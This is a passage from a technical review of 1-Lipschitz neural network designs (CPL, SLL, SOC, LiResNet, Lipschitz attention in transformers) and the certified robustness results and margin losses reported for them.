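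0.5x + 0.774 ReLU(ReLU(0.866x))

satisfies all of them for a constant of 1, but for positive x its slope is 0.5 + 0.774 × 0.866, or about 1.17. The cross term is zero when there is no skip connection, so the error doesn't affect their version for plain networks.

Juston and colleagues compared the two versions with other 1-Lipschitz designs on 121 tabular data sets from the public UCI repository. All networks had four layers and widths from 32 to 512. At a radius of 72/255, the residual version, LDLT-R, had an average reported CRA of 52.9%, compared with 49.8% for SLL and 55.9% for sandwich layers. LDLT-R did better than SLL on 83 of the 121 data sets. Without perturbations, the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

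Unless the code includes the missing term, the CRA figures for LDLT-R depend on an unproved Lipschitz bound, and part of its lead over SLL may come from blocks whose Lipschitz constant exceeds 1. The plain version, LDLT-L, does not have this problem. It had the highest average accuracy without perturbations, 72.2%, but its CRA at 72/255 was only 42.9%.

Juston and colleagues also report that the residual version becomes numerically unstable in deep networks. For convolutions with circular padding, the method can construct the matrices separately at each frequency, but the complex-number arithmetic made training on CIFAR-10 too computationally demanding, so they have no results on images.

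## Is it easier to constrain a residual block than each linear layer?

It depends on the residual branch. In a CPL block, the branch applies a matrix W, an activation and then Wᵀ, and one estimate of ‖W‖ is enough to make the whole block 1-Lipschitz. If the branch uses two unrelated matrices, each norm is still easy to estimate, but the Lipschitz constant of the block is hard to compute.

### Counting the norms

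Suppose a residual branch has two convolutions with an activation between them. Constraining each layer requires two norm estimates and proves only that the branch is 1-Lipschitz, so adding the skip connection gives a bound of 2. A CPL block also performs two convolutions, but they share one kernel, so it requires only one norm estimate, and the whole block has a bound of 1.

Needing one fewer norm estimate saves little computation. Power iteration applies the convolution and its transpose to a single image-sized array, while a training step applies them to a whole batch. With 256 images per batch, one round adds about 0.4% to the block's forward computation. The main benefit of the CPL block is that its bound already includes the skip connection.

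This benefit disappears for an unrestricted branch. Computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is NP-hard, and adding a skip connection doesn't help. To see this, take any such network g, let s be its Lipschitz constant, and build the block

r(x, y) = (x, y + g(x)).

The block's branch sends (x, y) to (0, g(x)), where g has Lipschitz constant s. The block's own Lipschitz constant is (s + √(s² + 4))/2, which grows with s, so computing it would also give s. The shared weights and the minus sign, not the skip connection, therefore make a block easy to constrain.

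### Computation, tightness and gradients

The main alternative to CPL is a stack of orthogonal or nearly orthogonal linear layers. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau et al., 2024) counts the operations that seven designs need. With c channels, the number of training operations for CPL and SOC grows with c², as it does for an ordinary convolution. AOL, SLL, BCOP, Cayley and LOT also transform their weights at every update, and the operations this takes grow with c³. By the paper's formulas, the AOL rescaling for a 3 × 3 convolution with 512 channels on a 4 × 4 grid takes slightly more operations than convolving a batch of 256 images. Power iteration takes about 1/256 as many.

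The speed ranking changes after training, because BCOP and AOL then run as fast as ordinary convolutions, while CPL and SLL need two convolutions per block. During training, a CPL or SLL block keeps about three image-sized arrays in memory, compared with one for an ordinary convolution.

CPL can also give a looser certificate, because its blocks don't preserve length. A single block usually attains its bound of 1. For example, wherever all its neurons are off, the block is the identity. But different blocks can shrink different directions. Take two blocks with

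W₁ = diag(1, 1/√2) and W₂ = diag(1/√2, 1),

and suppose that the biases keep every neuron on for all inputs of interest. The first block multiplies changes in the two coordinates by −1 and 0, and the second multiplies them by 0 and −1. Together they send all these inputs to the same output. The certified constant is 1, but the true constant over these inputs is 0, and no gradient passes back through the pair. Square orthogonal layers with MaxMin cannot do this, because their Jacobians preserve length almost everywhere.

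### Seven layers in the same network

Meunier and colleagues compared CPL with SOC and Cayley layers in different architectures because they considered the layers too different to share the same one. Prach and colleagues put all seven designs into the same 27-layer network, with the same loss and optimizer. MaxMin can't replace the activation inside a CPL or SLL block, but it can follow the block. In preliminary tests, this worked better than using the blocks alone.

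They trained networks of four sizes, from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters, varying the number of channels but not the depth. Every design got the same training time, 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU, so networks with faster layers could make more passes over the training images. For each design, size and data set, they tried 16 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay (12 on Imagenette) and kept the one with the highest CRA on images held out from training. Two of the researchers, Prach and Lampert, had introduced AOL, which did not perform best.

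The table gives the best CRA that a network of any size reached at a radius of 36/255 after 24 hours of training. The second column shows how many passes through CIFAR the 25-million-parameter network could make in two hours. Imagenette contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, here with images of 256 × 256 pixels.

| Layer | Epochs in 2 hours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
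|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 522 | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| SLL | 353 | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| SOC | 201 | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| AOL | 367 | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| LOT | 11 | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | not reported |
| BCOP | 94 | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 70 | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

SOC, a linear layer, had the highest CRA on both CIFAR datasets. CPL came second on those and first on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, CPL led SOC by 61.6% to 60.3% after two hours, but SOC led by 66.0% to 64.7% after ten. The published tables give one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of less than a percentage point are weak evidence.

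Compared with an ordinary convolution, CPL trained only slightly more slowly, while SOC took about three times as long. LOT needed so much memory that its largest version did not fit on an 80 GB GPU. Considering speed, memory and accuracy together, Prach and colleagues recommend CPL in general, SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when the finished network must run fast.

The *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024) reports that CPL was very sensitive to its starting weights, and that long training runs sometimes ended in numerical errors and had to be restarted with a different random seed. One CIFAR-100 network failed in both the 10-hour and 24-hour runs. The original CPL paper did not specify how to choose the starting weights, so Prach and colleagues used SLL's method.

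### Does the skip connection explain the ranking?

Prach and colleagues think the main factor is how easily a layer can act as the identity. CPL and SLL contain a skip connection, and SOC's series begins with x. All three divide by an upper bound on how much their weights can stretch an input. When that bound is loose, they change x only slightly, so the layer is close to the identity. AOL and LOT lack this property but started training at the identity, while BCOP and Cayley had neither advantage.

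MaxMin may explain why this matters. It preserves the length of gradients but can reduce the distance between two inputs, as when it maps both (3, 1) and (1, 3) to (3, 1). If the two values in a pair are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and variance, sorting them removes about 32% of their variance. Sorting them again removes nothing, because they are already in order. Near-identity layers mostly keep that order, but a layer that mixes the channels breaks it, so the next MaxMin brings more inputs closer together. Prach and colleagues suspect that this loss of variance leads to small differences between scores, and therefore small margins.

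They also suggest that CPL, SLL and SOC tolerate large training steps well. These layers' upper bounds are usually tight for only a small share of the possible weights, so an overly large update tends to move the layer towards the identity without removing the signal.

The ranking only partly fits this explanation. SLL has a skip connection, but AOL beat it on every data set except CIFAR-10, and LOT beat it on every data set where both have results. BCOP came second on Imagenette. SOC fits, but it is an orthogonal linear layer, so its success does not support bounding a nonlinear block as a whole.

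Vanishing gradients do not seem to favor either design. CPL, SLL and AOL can all shrink gradients, but Prach and colleagues found no sign that this hurt them. AOL layers start as the identity, which avoids the decay that Juston and colleagues calculated for independent random weights. Sandwich layers, which have no skip connection, did suffer from vanishing gradients. In a small test network, the gradient norm was 0.18 at the last linear layer and 0.0000003 at the first convolution, so Prach and colleagues left Sandwich layers out of the main comparison.

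### Replacing LiResNet blocks with SLL

A test in the LiResNet paper seems to support the opposite conclusion. When Hu and colleagues replaced the linear blocks in their 12-block, 512-channel network with SLL layers, CRA at 36/255 fell from 66.9% to 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.3% to 30.2% on CIFAR-100.

They wanted to know why the largest published SLL network had reached 65.8% on CIFAR-10. That network had 236 million parameters, many of them in wide dense layers, compared with 49 million in their own. They concluded that its size probably mattered more than the way SLL bounds a block.

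The result is also relevant to the idea that a loose bound limits conventional residual networks. SLL proves a bound of 1 for a nonlinear residual block, yet it scored no better than the conventional 12-block network with the 1 + Lip(g) bound, which had reached 60.0% with half as many channels. Perhaps the shared weights or the training settings cancelled the benefit of the tighter bound.

A serious concern is that Hu and colleagues, who report the substitution in a footnote, do not say whether they adjusted the loss, learning rate or starting weights for SLL. Lipschitz layers can need very different settings. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) used learning rates of about 0.025 for AOL, 0.1 for SOC and 0.4 for CPL. Prach and colleagues, who searched for good settings, got 62.8% from SLL with about 25 million parameters. Their network differed in other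 ways too, but 59.5% is probably not the best SLL can do.

The two studies conflict less than their recommendations suggest, because they compared different designs. Hu and colleagues did not test CPL or SOC in the LiResNet architecture. Prach and colleagues compared only layers with a fixed Lipschitz bound of 1. They did not train LiResNet, which lets individual blocks exceed that bound and instead penalizes the product of the layer norms in its loss. SLL did worse than the leading designs in both studies. On CIFAR-10, each study's best design was a linear layer that can easily stay near the identity, followed by MaxMin.

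The training procedures also differed. Hu and colleagues trained for 800 epochs, however long that took, altered the CIFAR images more heavily, and used EMMA, a loss that pushes the correct score away from all the other classes at once. Prach and colleagues used a fixed time limit, simple crops and flips, and a loss with a fixed target margin. Such choices can affect results as much as the layer does. Prach and colleagues' CPL network, with 25 million parameters, reached 65.1% on CIFAR-10, while Meunier and colleagues' largest network, with 236 million, reached 64.4%.

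Hu and colleagues also say that orthogonal convolutions would work in LiResNet, but that penalizing the norms gave better results with much less computation. They give no figures for this comparison. Cayley, BCOP and SOC did not easily fit into memory with ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels.

Newer evidence does not settle the choice. In the 2025 comparison on tabular data described earlier, sandwich layers had a higher average CRA than SLL, despite SLL's skip connection. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the designs in their 2026 tutorial, because the best choice depends on memory, computing power, architecture and radius. They refer readers to the 2024 study, which Brau co-wrote, for a systematic comparison.

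### Which functions can each design approximate?

No 1-Lipschitz network can closely approximate a steep function such as 10x. A design reduces expressive power further only if it also excludes some 1-Lipschitz functions. Researchers usually show that it excludes none with the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which Anil and colleagues proved in their work on GroupSort.

Take a closed and bounded set of inputs, and a collection of 1-Lipschitz functions on it with a single output each. The theorem requires two things:

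- If f and g are in the collection, so are max{f, g} and min{f, g}.
- For any two inputs x and y and any values a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some function in the collection equals a at x and b at y.

The collection then contains functions arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function on the set.

To see why, let h be the target and ε the permitted error. For each pair of inputs x and y, choose a function from the collection that equals h at both. For a fixed x, each chosen function is above h − ε near its own y, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the input set because it is closed and bounded. The maximum of the corresponding functions is therefore above h − ε everywhere and still equals h at x. The maximum built this way for each x is below h + ε near that x, so the minimum of finitely many of these maxima is within ε of h everywhere.

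GroupSort networks satisfy the first condition because sorting produces maxima and minima. Anil and colleagues used this to prove that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. But as Brau and colleagues point out, the proof constrains the layers in the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm that most certificates use.

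A network must compute both f and g before it can take their maximum. If the input moves by a distance t, both values can change by t. Neither value then changes by more than t, but the change in the pair (f, g) has Euclidean length √2 t. Copying the input into two separate subnetworks can therefore break the Euclidean limit, even though max{f, g} satisfies it.

### How a residual block computes a maximum

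Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, apply the theorem to residual blocks of the CPL type with ReLU. A block with one neuron can turn a pair (f, g) into its maximum and minimum. Set

W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), b = 0 and τ = 2.

W has norm 1, so this is a permitted step. The neuron receives (g − f)/√2, and the block returns

(f + ReLU(g − f), g − ReLU(g − f)) = (max{f, g}, min{f, g}).

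The block computes exactly MaxMin. If f is larger, the neuron is off and the pair passes through unchanged. If g is larger, the block swaps the two values. For (1, 3), it adds 2 to the first and subtracts 2 from the second, which gives (3, 1).

The second condition holds because these networks include every affine function with slope at most 1, and such a function can take any two values that the Lipschitz bound allows at two points. Since both conditions hold, the networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, given enough width and depth. This answers, for functions with one output, the question that Meunier and colleagues left open about CPL. It also shows that a suitable skip connection around ReLU removes its weakness in norm-constrained networks.

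Murari and colleagues' second proof shows how to build such a network. Any continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces is a maximum of minima of linear functions with offsets. For example, |x| is max{x, −x}. If the whole function is 1-Lipschitz, each linear function has slope at most 1. Blocks that compute maxima and minima can therefore represent every such function exactly.

However, these networks are not always certifiable. Murari and colleagues leave the norm of the first matrix unrestricted and require only that the complete network is 1-Lipschitz. A network that first computes k linear functions side by side may need a first matrix of norm √k, which makes its layer product bound √k even though its true Lipschitz constant is 1. With 100 linear functions, the certified radii would be ten times smaller than the true constant allows.

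Their second theorem deals with this problem for functions with one output. It covers networks with norm-constrained linear maps between the residual blocks, so every layer satisfies a simple norm limit. These networks can still approximate every such 1-Lipschitz function, even when the width is fixed and only the depth can grow.

For dense layers with bounded inputs, three CPL blocks can replace one orthogonal layer with MaxMin. As shown earlier, a chain of linear descent steps can produce any orthogonal matrix. Two steps are enough, just as a rotation of the plane is two reflections in a row. A CPL block can compute each step, up to a constant offset, if its biases are large enough to keep its neurons on, and later biases can cancel the offsets. The third block computes MaxMin. The shared weights restrict what one block can compute, but adding more blocks can compensate.

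### Functions with several outputs

A classifier has one score per class, so theorems about a single output do not cover it directly. Murari and colleagues state that their approximation result extends to functions with several outputs. Brau and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this case is still unknown.

The extension to several outputs does hold if the first matrix is unrestricted. Any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs can be closely approximated by another 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces. Smoothing the original function, scaling it down slightly and interpolating between the points of a fine grid gives such an approximation. A chain of blocks can represent each output of the approximation exactly, so running one chain per output in parallel represents the whole approximation.

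But the norm of the first matrix again increases because it copies the input for every chain, so the layer norms don't prove that the combined network is 1-Lipschitz. The argument therefore doesn't settle the case that matters for certified classifiers, where every layer must satisfy its own norm limit.

For now, training seems to be a greater obstacle than expressive power. An approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. The *Technical Appendix* to the seven-layer comparison argues that all seven designs can represent similar functions and would reach similar accuracy if trained to convergence. In practice, training does not converge because the training loss falls only logarithmically with the number of epochs. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* also notes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally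 have more trouble fitting the training data than generalizing from it.

### When each approach is easier

Constraining the whole block is easier when the designer can choose the branch and accept CPL's restrictions on weights, activation and layer size. CPL then suits large images and short training times particularly well, because its norm estimate takes almost no computation and its skip connection keeps deep networks trainable.

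Constraining each layer is easier when the branch contains several unrelated matrices or when an existing network's weights cannot change. In both cases, the layer norms quickly give a valid but usually loose bound. In a new design without a nonlinear branch, orthogonal layers are better if the network must preserve gradient length.

For a linear block such as LiResNet's, constraining the block is the same as constraining each linear layer. It is still difficult to constrain a whole block with an ordinary branch of two or three separate convolutions, although each layer is easy to constrain on its own.

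## Can transformer blocks be bounded in the same way?

The same approach works for only part of a transformer block, which consists of two residual blocks in a row. One of them can take the form of a CPL block, but the other contains attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form.

Transformers are the architecture behind large language models and many image classifiers. They split the input into N tokens, such as word fragments or small square image patches, and represent each token as a vector. In every block, attention mixes information between tokens, then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Each step has its own skip connection.

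The feed-forward part usually applies two matrices with an activation between them, so it is an ordinary residual block with the loose bound 1 + Lip(g). Replacing it with a CPL block gives a bound of 1. This bound also holds for the whole sequence, because the squared distance between two sequences is the sum of the squared distances between their corresponding tokens.

### How attention works

Attention multiplies each token xᵢ by three matrices, which gives a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the values:

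Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢᵀkⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢᵀkₗ/√d)

and d is the length of the query vectors. Tokens whose keys point the same way as the query get more weight. A real model runs several of these heads side by side and combines their outputs with another matrix.

Attention with constant weights Pᵢⱼ would be linear, and its Lipschitz constant would be its spectral norm. In self-attention, the input determines both the weights and the values they multiply. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the resulting function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

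Two tokens are enough to show this. Let them be single numbers s and t, and set d and all three matrices to 1. The output for the first token is

ps + (1 − p)t, where p = exp(s²) / (exp(s²) + exp(st)).

At s = 0, both weights are ½ whatever t is, so the output is t/2. Increasing s moves weight towards t at a rate of t/4, and each unit of weight that moves changes the output by t. The direct effect of s adds ½, so the slope is ½ + t²/4. This is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases. With t = 10, moving s from 0 to 0.1 raises the output from 5 to about 7.3.

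Kim and colleagues prove the general case the same way, by placing one token at zero and showing that the slope grows with the variance of the other tokens.

Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies queries by keys. Hu and colleagues' LiResNet paper attributes the difficulty to the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, but Luo and colleagues show that softmax alone has a Lipschitz constant of ½. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) also identifies the multiplication as the cause, and proves that finding the worst-case change in an attention head's output is NP-hard when each input number can vary within its own interval.

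### Limiting the size of the inputs

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, as image pixels are. In the example, the slope at s = 0 is at most 0.75 if |t| ≤ 1. Kim and colleagues point out that a finite constant can still be far too large to use. The inputs to later attention layers also depend on the weights of earlier ones, so each layer needs its own input limit. Passing the inputs through a sigmoid would give every layer the same limit, but gradients could vanish where the sigmoid is flat.

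Standard transformers already limit token size through layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so every token ends up with about the same length. But when the standard deviation is close to zero, a small change in the token can change the output a lot. For example, layer normalization maps (0.01, −0.01) to (1, −1) and (−0.01, 0.01) to (−1, 1), which makes the distance between the two tokens 100 times larger. With smaller entries, the factor would be even larger.

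*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that layer normalization is not Lipschitz, while Kim and colleagues state that it is. Both can be right, because implementations add a small constant ε to the variance, which limits the stretching to a factor of 1/√ε. This factor is about 316 when ε = 10⁻⁵, a common default. A 12-block transformer with two normalizations per block could then have a factor of 10⁶⁰ from normalization alone.

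Every residual branch of a standard transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant if normalization comes at the start of the branch, but the product of the block bounds is far too large to certify robustness.

### Comparing distances instead of directions

Kim and colleagues changed the weights so that they depend on the distance between query and key:

Pᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d), with W_Q = W_K.

In the two-token example, a distant t can no longer have a large effect. At s = 0 its weight is 1/(1 + exp(t²)), which shrinks much faster than t² grows. The slope of the first output with respect to s never exceeds about 1.3. The two matrices have to be equal. Otherwise a query could match the key of a distant token, and Kim and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant is then infinite again.

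Their Euclidean bound for one head is

√(N/d) (4φ⁻¹(N − 1) + 1) × (norms of the weight matrices), where φ(x) = x exp(x + 1).

The bounded version also multiplies the tokens by an extra matrix built from W_Q. Its bound grows roughly like √N log N, where N is the number of tokens. If d = 64 and all the weight norms are 1, the bound is about 10 for 64 tokens and 29 for 256. The skip connection adds 1, so the bound for 64 tokens becomes about 11, and twelve such blocks have a bound of about 4 × 10¹², before counting the feed-forward parts.

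If distances are measured by the largest entry instead of Euclidean length, the bound grows only like log N. Kim and colleagues searched for inputs where the function is steepest, using 100 to 1,000 tokens that were each a single number, and the slopes they found grew at about the same rate. The function's true Lipschitz constant therefore seems to grow with sequence length, as the bound does.

They tested the layer on predicting text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, standard transformers failed to train beyond 10 layers, while distance-based ones trained with 18, the most that fit on their GPU. To make the block invertible, as Behrmann and colleagues did, they divided the attention branch by its bound. This raised the test loss of two-layer models from 1.168 to 1.246. Adding layers made up most of the difference, and the best losses were 1.008 without the division and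 1.029 with it. The division limits only the branch, so the bound for each attention block can still be close to 2.

### LipsFormer

Qi and colleagues changed several parts of the transformer. Their CenterNorm subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so its Lipschitz constant is D/(D − 1) for tokens with D entries, which is practically 1. Their attention divides every query, key and value by its length, with a small ε to avoid dividing by zero, so the scores depend only on angles. They also multiply each residual branch by a learned factor that starts at 0.1 or 0.2. If every branch had a Lipschitz constant of 1, a factor of 0.1 would reduce the bound for 24 branches from about 17 million to about 10.

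The attention branch, however, has a much larger bound. Like layer normalization, dividing a vector by its length can greatly amplify small changes when the vector is short, and the bound contains a factor of 1/√ε. It also grows with N², where N is the number of tokens. With 64 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁴ and every other factor equal to 1, the bound is about 830,000.

Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer to make training stable. Its bound applies at the start of training, and they do not constrain the weights afterwards, though they note that one could. Transformers usually need a warm-up period with small learning rates, but LipsFormer reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet without one. A second version reached 83.5%, though neither figure is a certified accuracy.

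Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, add that LipsFormer's official code sets ε to zero when it normalizes queries and keys. That may remove the bound.

### Attention as a descent step

CPL gets its bound of 1 from a gradient-descent step on a convex function, and attention can take the same form. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, start from

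f(x) = log Σⱼ exp(xᵀAyⱼ),

where x is the token being updated, the yⱼ are the tokens it attends to (the context), and A is a matrix. The gradient of f is Σⱼ pⱼAyⱼ, where pⱼ are the softmax weights of the scores xᵀAyⱼ. This is an attention layer whose value matrix is also A. The second derivatives of f form the covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ under these weights. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and R², where R is the largest length that any Ayⱼ can have. The block

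x − η Σⱼ pⱼAyⱼ

is therefore 1-Lipschitz in x if 0 ≤ η ≤ 2/R². The minus sign, the shared weights and the step limit all have counterparts in CPL, where the limit is 2/‖W‖². But R depends on the size of the tokens, so the network has to track that size from layer to layer.

The bound of 1 also assumes that the context stays fixed. In an image classifier, a perturbation can change every token, including the ones attended to. Suppose a sequence has a single token s between −1 and 1, and A = −1. Then R = 1, and η = 2 is allowed. With a fixed context y, the block returns s + 2y, which has slope 1 in s. But if the token attends to itself, y = s and the block returns 3s, which has slope 3.

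Furuya and colleagues bound the effect of the context separately, with a finite constant that depends on the range of the tokens and on the depth. They prove that these networks can approximate any scalar-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and Lipschitz in the context. Their theorem, like Murari's first theorem for residual networks, puts no limit on the norm of the first matrix, so it does not give a practical way to certify a classifier. They also mention an anonymous 2026 paper that builds a 1-Lipschitz self-attention layer from implicit descent steps, which evaluate the gradient at the end of the step.

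### Enforcing a bound throughout training

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers whose weight norms stay below a chosen limit throughout training. They used Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm. With such updates, ordinary weight decay is enough to limit the weight norm. If each step multiplies a weight matrix W by 1 − λη and adds an update of norm at most η, a norm of 1/λ cannot grow, because (1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ. AdamW, the more common optimizer, has no such limit on its updates.

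They also tried spectral normalization and a method of their own called spectral soft cap, which changes each singular value σ in two steps:

σ ← σ − ασ³, then σ ← σ + ασ³.

Larger singular values shrink more. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.973, while 0.1 hardly changes. Newhouse and colleagues proved that there is always an α that keeps the norm within the limit after a Muon update.

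The architecture changes too. It has no layer normalization, and attention divides its scores by d instead of √d. If the entries of the queries and keys have a root mean square of at most 1, their dot product is at most d, so the scores stay between −1 and 1. The skip connection becomes the weighted average

((K − 1)/K) x + (1/K) g(x),

where K is the number of layers. If every branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most B, the bound for K such blocks is (1 + (B − 1)/K)^K. For K = 24, this is 1 when B = 1, about 2,100 when B = 10, and about 10³⁹ when B = 1,000. Looser weight limits also allow larger activations, which increase B for the attention layers. To account for this, Newhouse and colleagues first bound the size of the activations layer by layer, then use those limits to bound the Lipschitz constant. They measure distance by the largest root mean square of any token, not by the Euclidean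 length of the whole sequence.

A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare text, predicted 60% of the validation tokens correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. Loosening the bound to 6.02 lowered the loss to 1.20.

With 145 million parameters and text from the internet, accuracy came at the price of enormous bounds.

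| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Standard baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text, and its Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful certificate. It was still stable. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline, and the same architecture failed to train without weight limits. Weight limits can therefore help training even when the proved bound is useless for certification, because stability depends on the activations and gradients that actually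 occur.

Newhouse and colleagues suggest that the small activations mean the bound is loose. The bound is very likely loose, but the size of an activation does not measure how quickly it changes with the input. Their robustness test used a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, not a transformer. It compared two networks with about 45% accuracy and bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and the one with the lower bound was more robust to attack.

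### Certified accuracy of vision transformers

Gupta and Verma (2023), in *CertViT*, tried to certify pretrained transformers. They replaced dot-product attention with Kim's distance-based version and retrained the network to adapt to it. On each layer, their algorithm then alternates between moving every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and adjusting the weights to keep the layer's outputs close to the original ones. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole network.

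The table gives results at a radius of 36/255. ViT and DeiT are families of vision transformers, and T, S and L stand for tiny, small and large.

| Data set | Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | CRA | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 46.2% | 21.6% | 9.1% | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT | 36.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% | 13.2 |
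| ImageNet | ViT-T/16 | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 10.9 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-T | 67.2% | 31.6% | 17.3% | 13.6 |
| ImageNet | ViT-S/16 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 0% | 72.9 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | 77.8% | 74.8% | 0% | 1.7 × 10⁹ |

Only two of the 14 ImageNet models, those with a nonzero CRA in the table, could certify any image. On CIFAR-10, a tighter bound would not have helped much, because the attack reduced accuracy to 42.7%. The large ImageNet model, by contrast, resisted the attack on most images, but its bound was far too high to prove anything. The 74.8% comes from only 1,000 images, and a stronger attack might have lowered it.

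These CRA figures need an independent check. Gupta and Verma describe how they bound dense, convolutional and attention layers, but not layer normalization, which standard vision transformers contain. If they used it in their networks but left it out of the calculation, the bounds are invalid. They also report a CRA of 69.1% on CIFAR-10 for a small convolutional network, higher than the 66.9% that LiResNet reached with far more parameters.

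Hu and colleagues tested transformers with LiResNet's training method. For attention, they used either OLSA, a Lipschitz version of self-attention, or a spatial MLP, which mixes the tokens with weights that are the same for every image. For the feed-forward part, they used either the usual two-layer branch or their own linear branch. The table gives CRA at 36/255.

| Mixing between tokens | Feed-forward branch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
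|---|---|---|---|
| OLSA | ordinary | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Spatial MLP | ordinary | 62.6% | 33.7% |
| Spatial MLP | linear | 63.3% | 36.5% |

Removing attention raised CRA by 6.0 and 5.3 percentage points, while making the feed-forward branch linear added only 0.7 and 2.8. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to the loose bounds of the attention layers and the loss of layer normalization. They did not combine OLSA with the linear branch, so the table doesn't show how much the linear branch would help a network with attention.

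The paper compares these results with LiResNet's 66.9% and 38.3%. It attributes those figures to the 256-channel network in this comparison but to the 512-channel one elsewhere. The best variant trails the smaller network by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, and it doesn't use attention.

The 2026 papers have not closed this gap. Ataei bounds one attention head near a particular input, with an error that shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, but a classifier contains many heads in sequence. Brau and colleagues still consider Lipschitz attention an open question. The billion-parameter LipNeXt uses other design choices from transformers but omits attention, because Hu and colleagues found no straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant.

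## How much robustness has been certified, and can the certificates be trusted?

The certified radius m/(√2 L) depends on both the margin m and the Lipschitz constant L. A network can satisfy a strict Lipschitz limit and still have margins too small to certify anything, as Li and colleagues' network with frozen convolutions did. Researchers therefore train Lipschitz networks with losses that enlarge the margins.

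### Losses that enlarge margins

For a training image, let the margin M be the score of the true class minus the highest other score, so M is negative when the network is wrong. With two classes, the image's weight in training is the size of cross-entropy's slope, 1/(1 + e^M). This weight depends on the scale of the scores, which L limits. With L = 100, an image with a margin of 5 has a weight of only 0.007, although it needs a margin of about 20 to be certified at a radius of 36/255. With L = 1, an image with a margin of 0.5 is easily certified at that radius, yet its weight is still 0.38. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't include the radius, so training can stop increasing margins too early or continue for too long.

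The hinge loss puts the radius ε into the formula:

max(0, √2 Lε − M).

It reaches zero once the image has its certificate, and larger margins earn nothing more. Brau and colleagues describe a smoother version, which Prach and Lampert developed from Tsuzuku's margin training. It subtracts an offset ξ from the true class's score and divides all scores by a temperature t before computing cross-entropy. Multiplied by t, the loss is

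t log(1 + Σ exp((Fⱼ − F_y + ξ)/t)),

where y is the true class and the sum runs over the other classes j. With ξ = √2 Lε, this approaches the hinge loss as t goes to zero. A higher temperature gives more weight to images that already have enough margin. For two classes and ξ = 0.2, an image with M = 0.5 has a weight of 0.05 at t = 0.1 and 0.43 at t = 1. High temperatures therefore favour certificates at large radii, at the cost of ordinary accuracy.

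GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2 Lε, so it is the highest exactly when the prediction has no certificate at ε. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the new one. GloRo computes L from the current weights in every forward pass, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by lowering L, and the layers don't need to be 1-Lipschitz.

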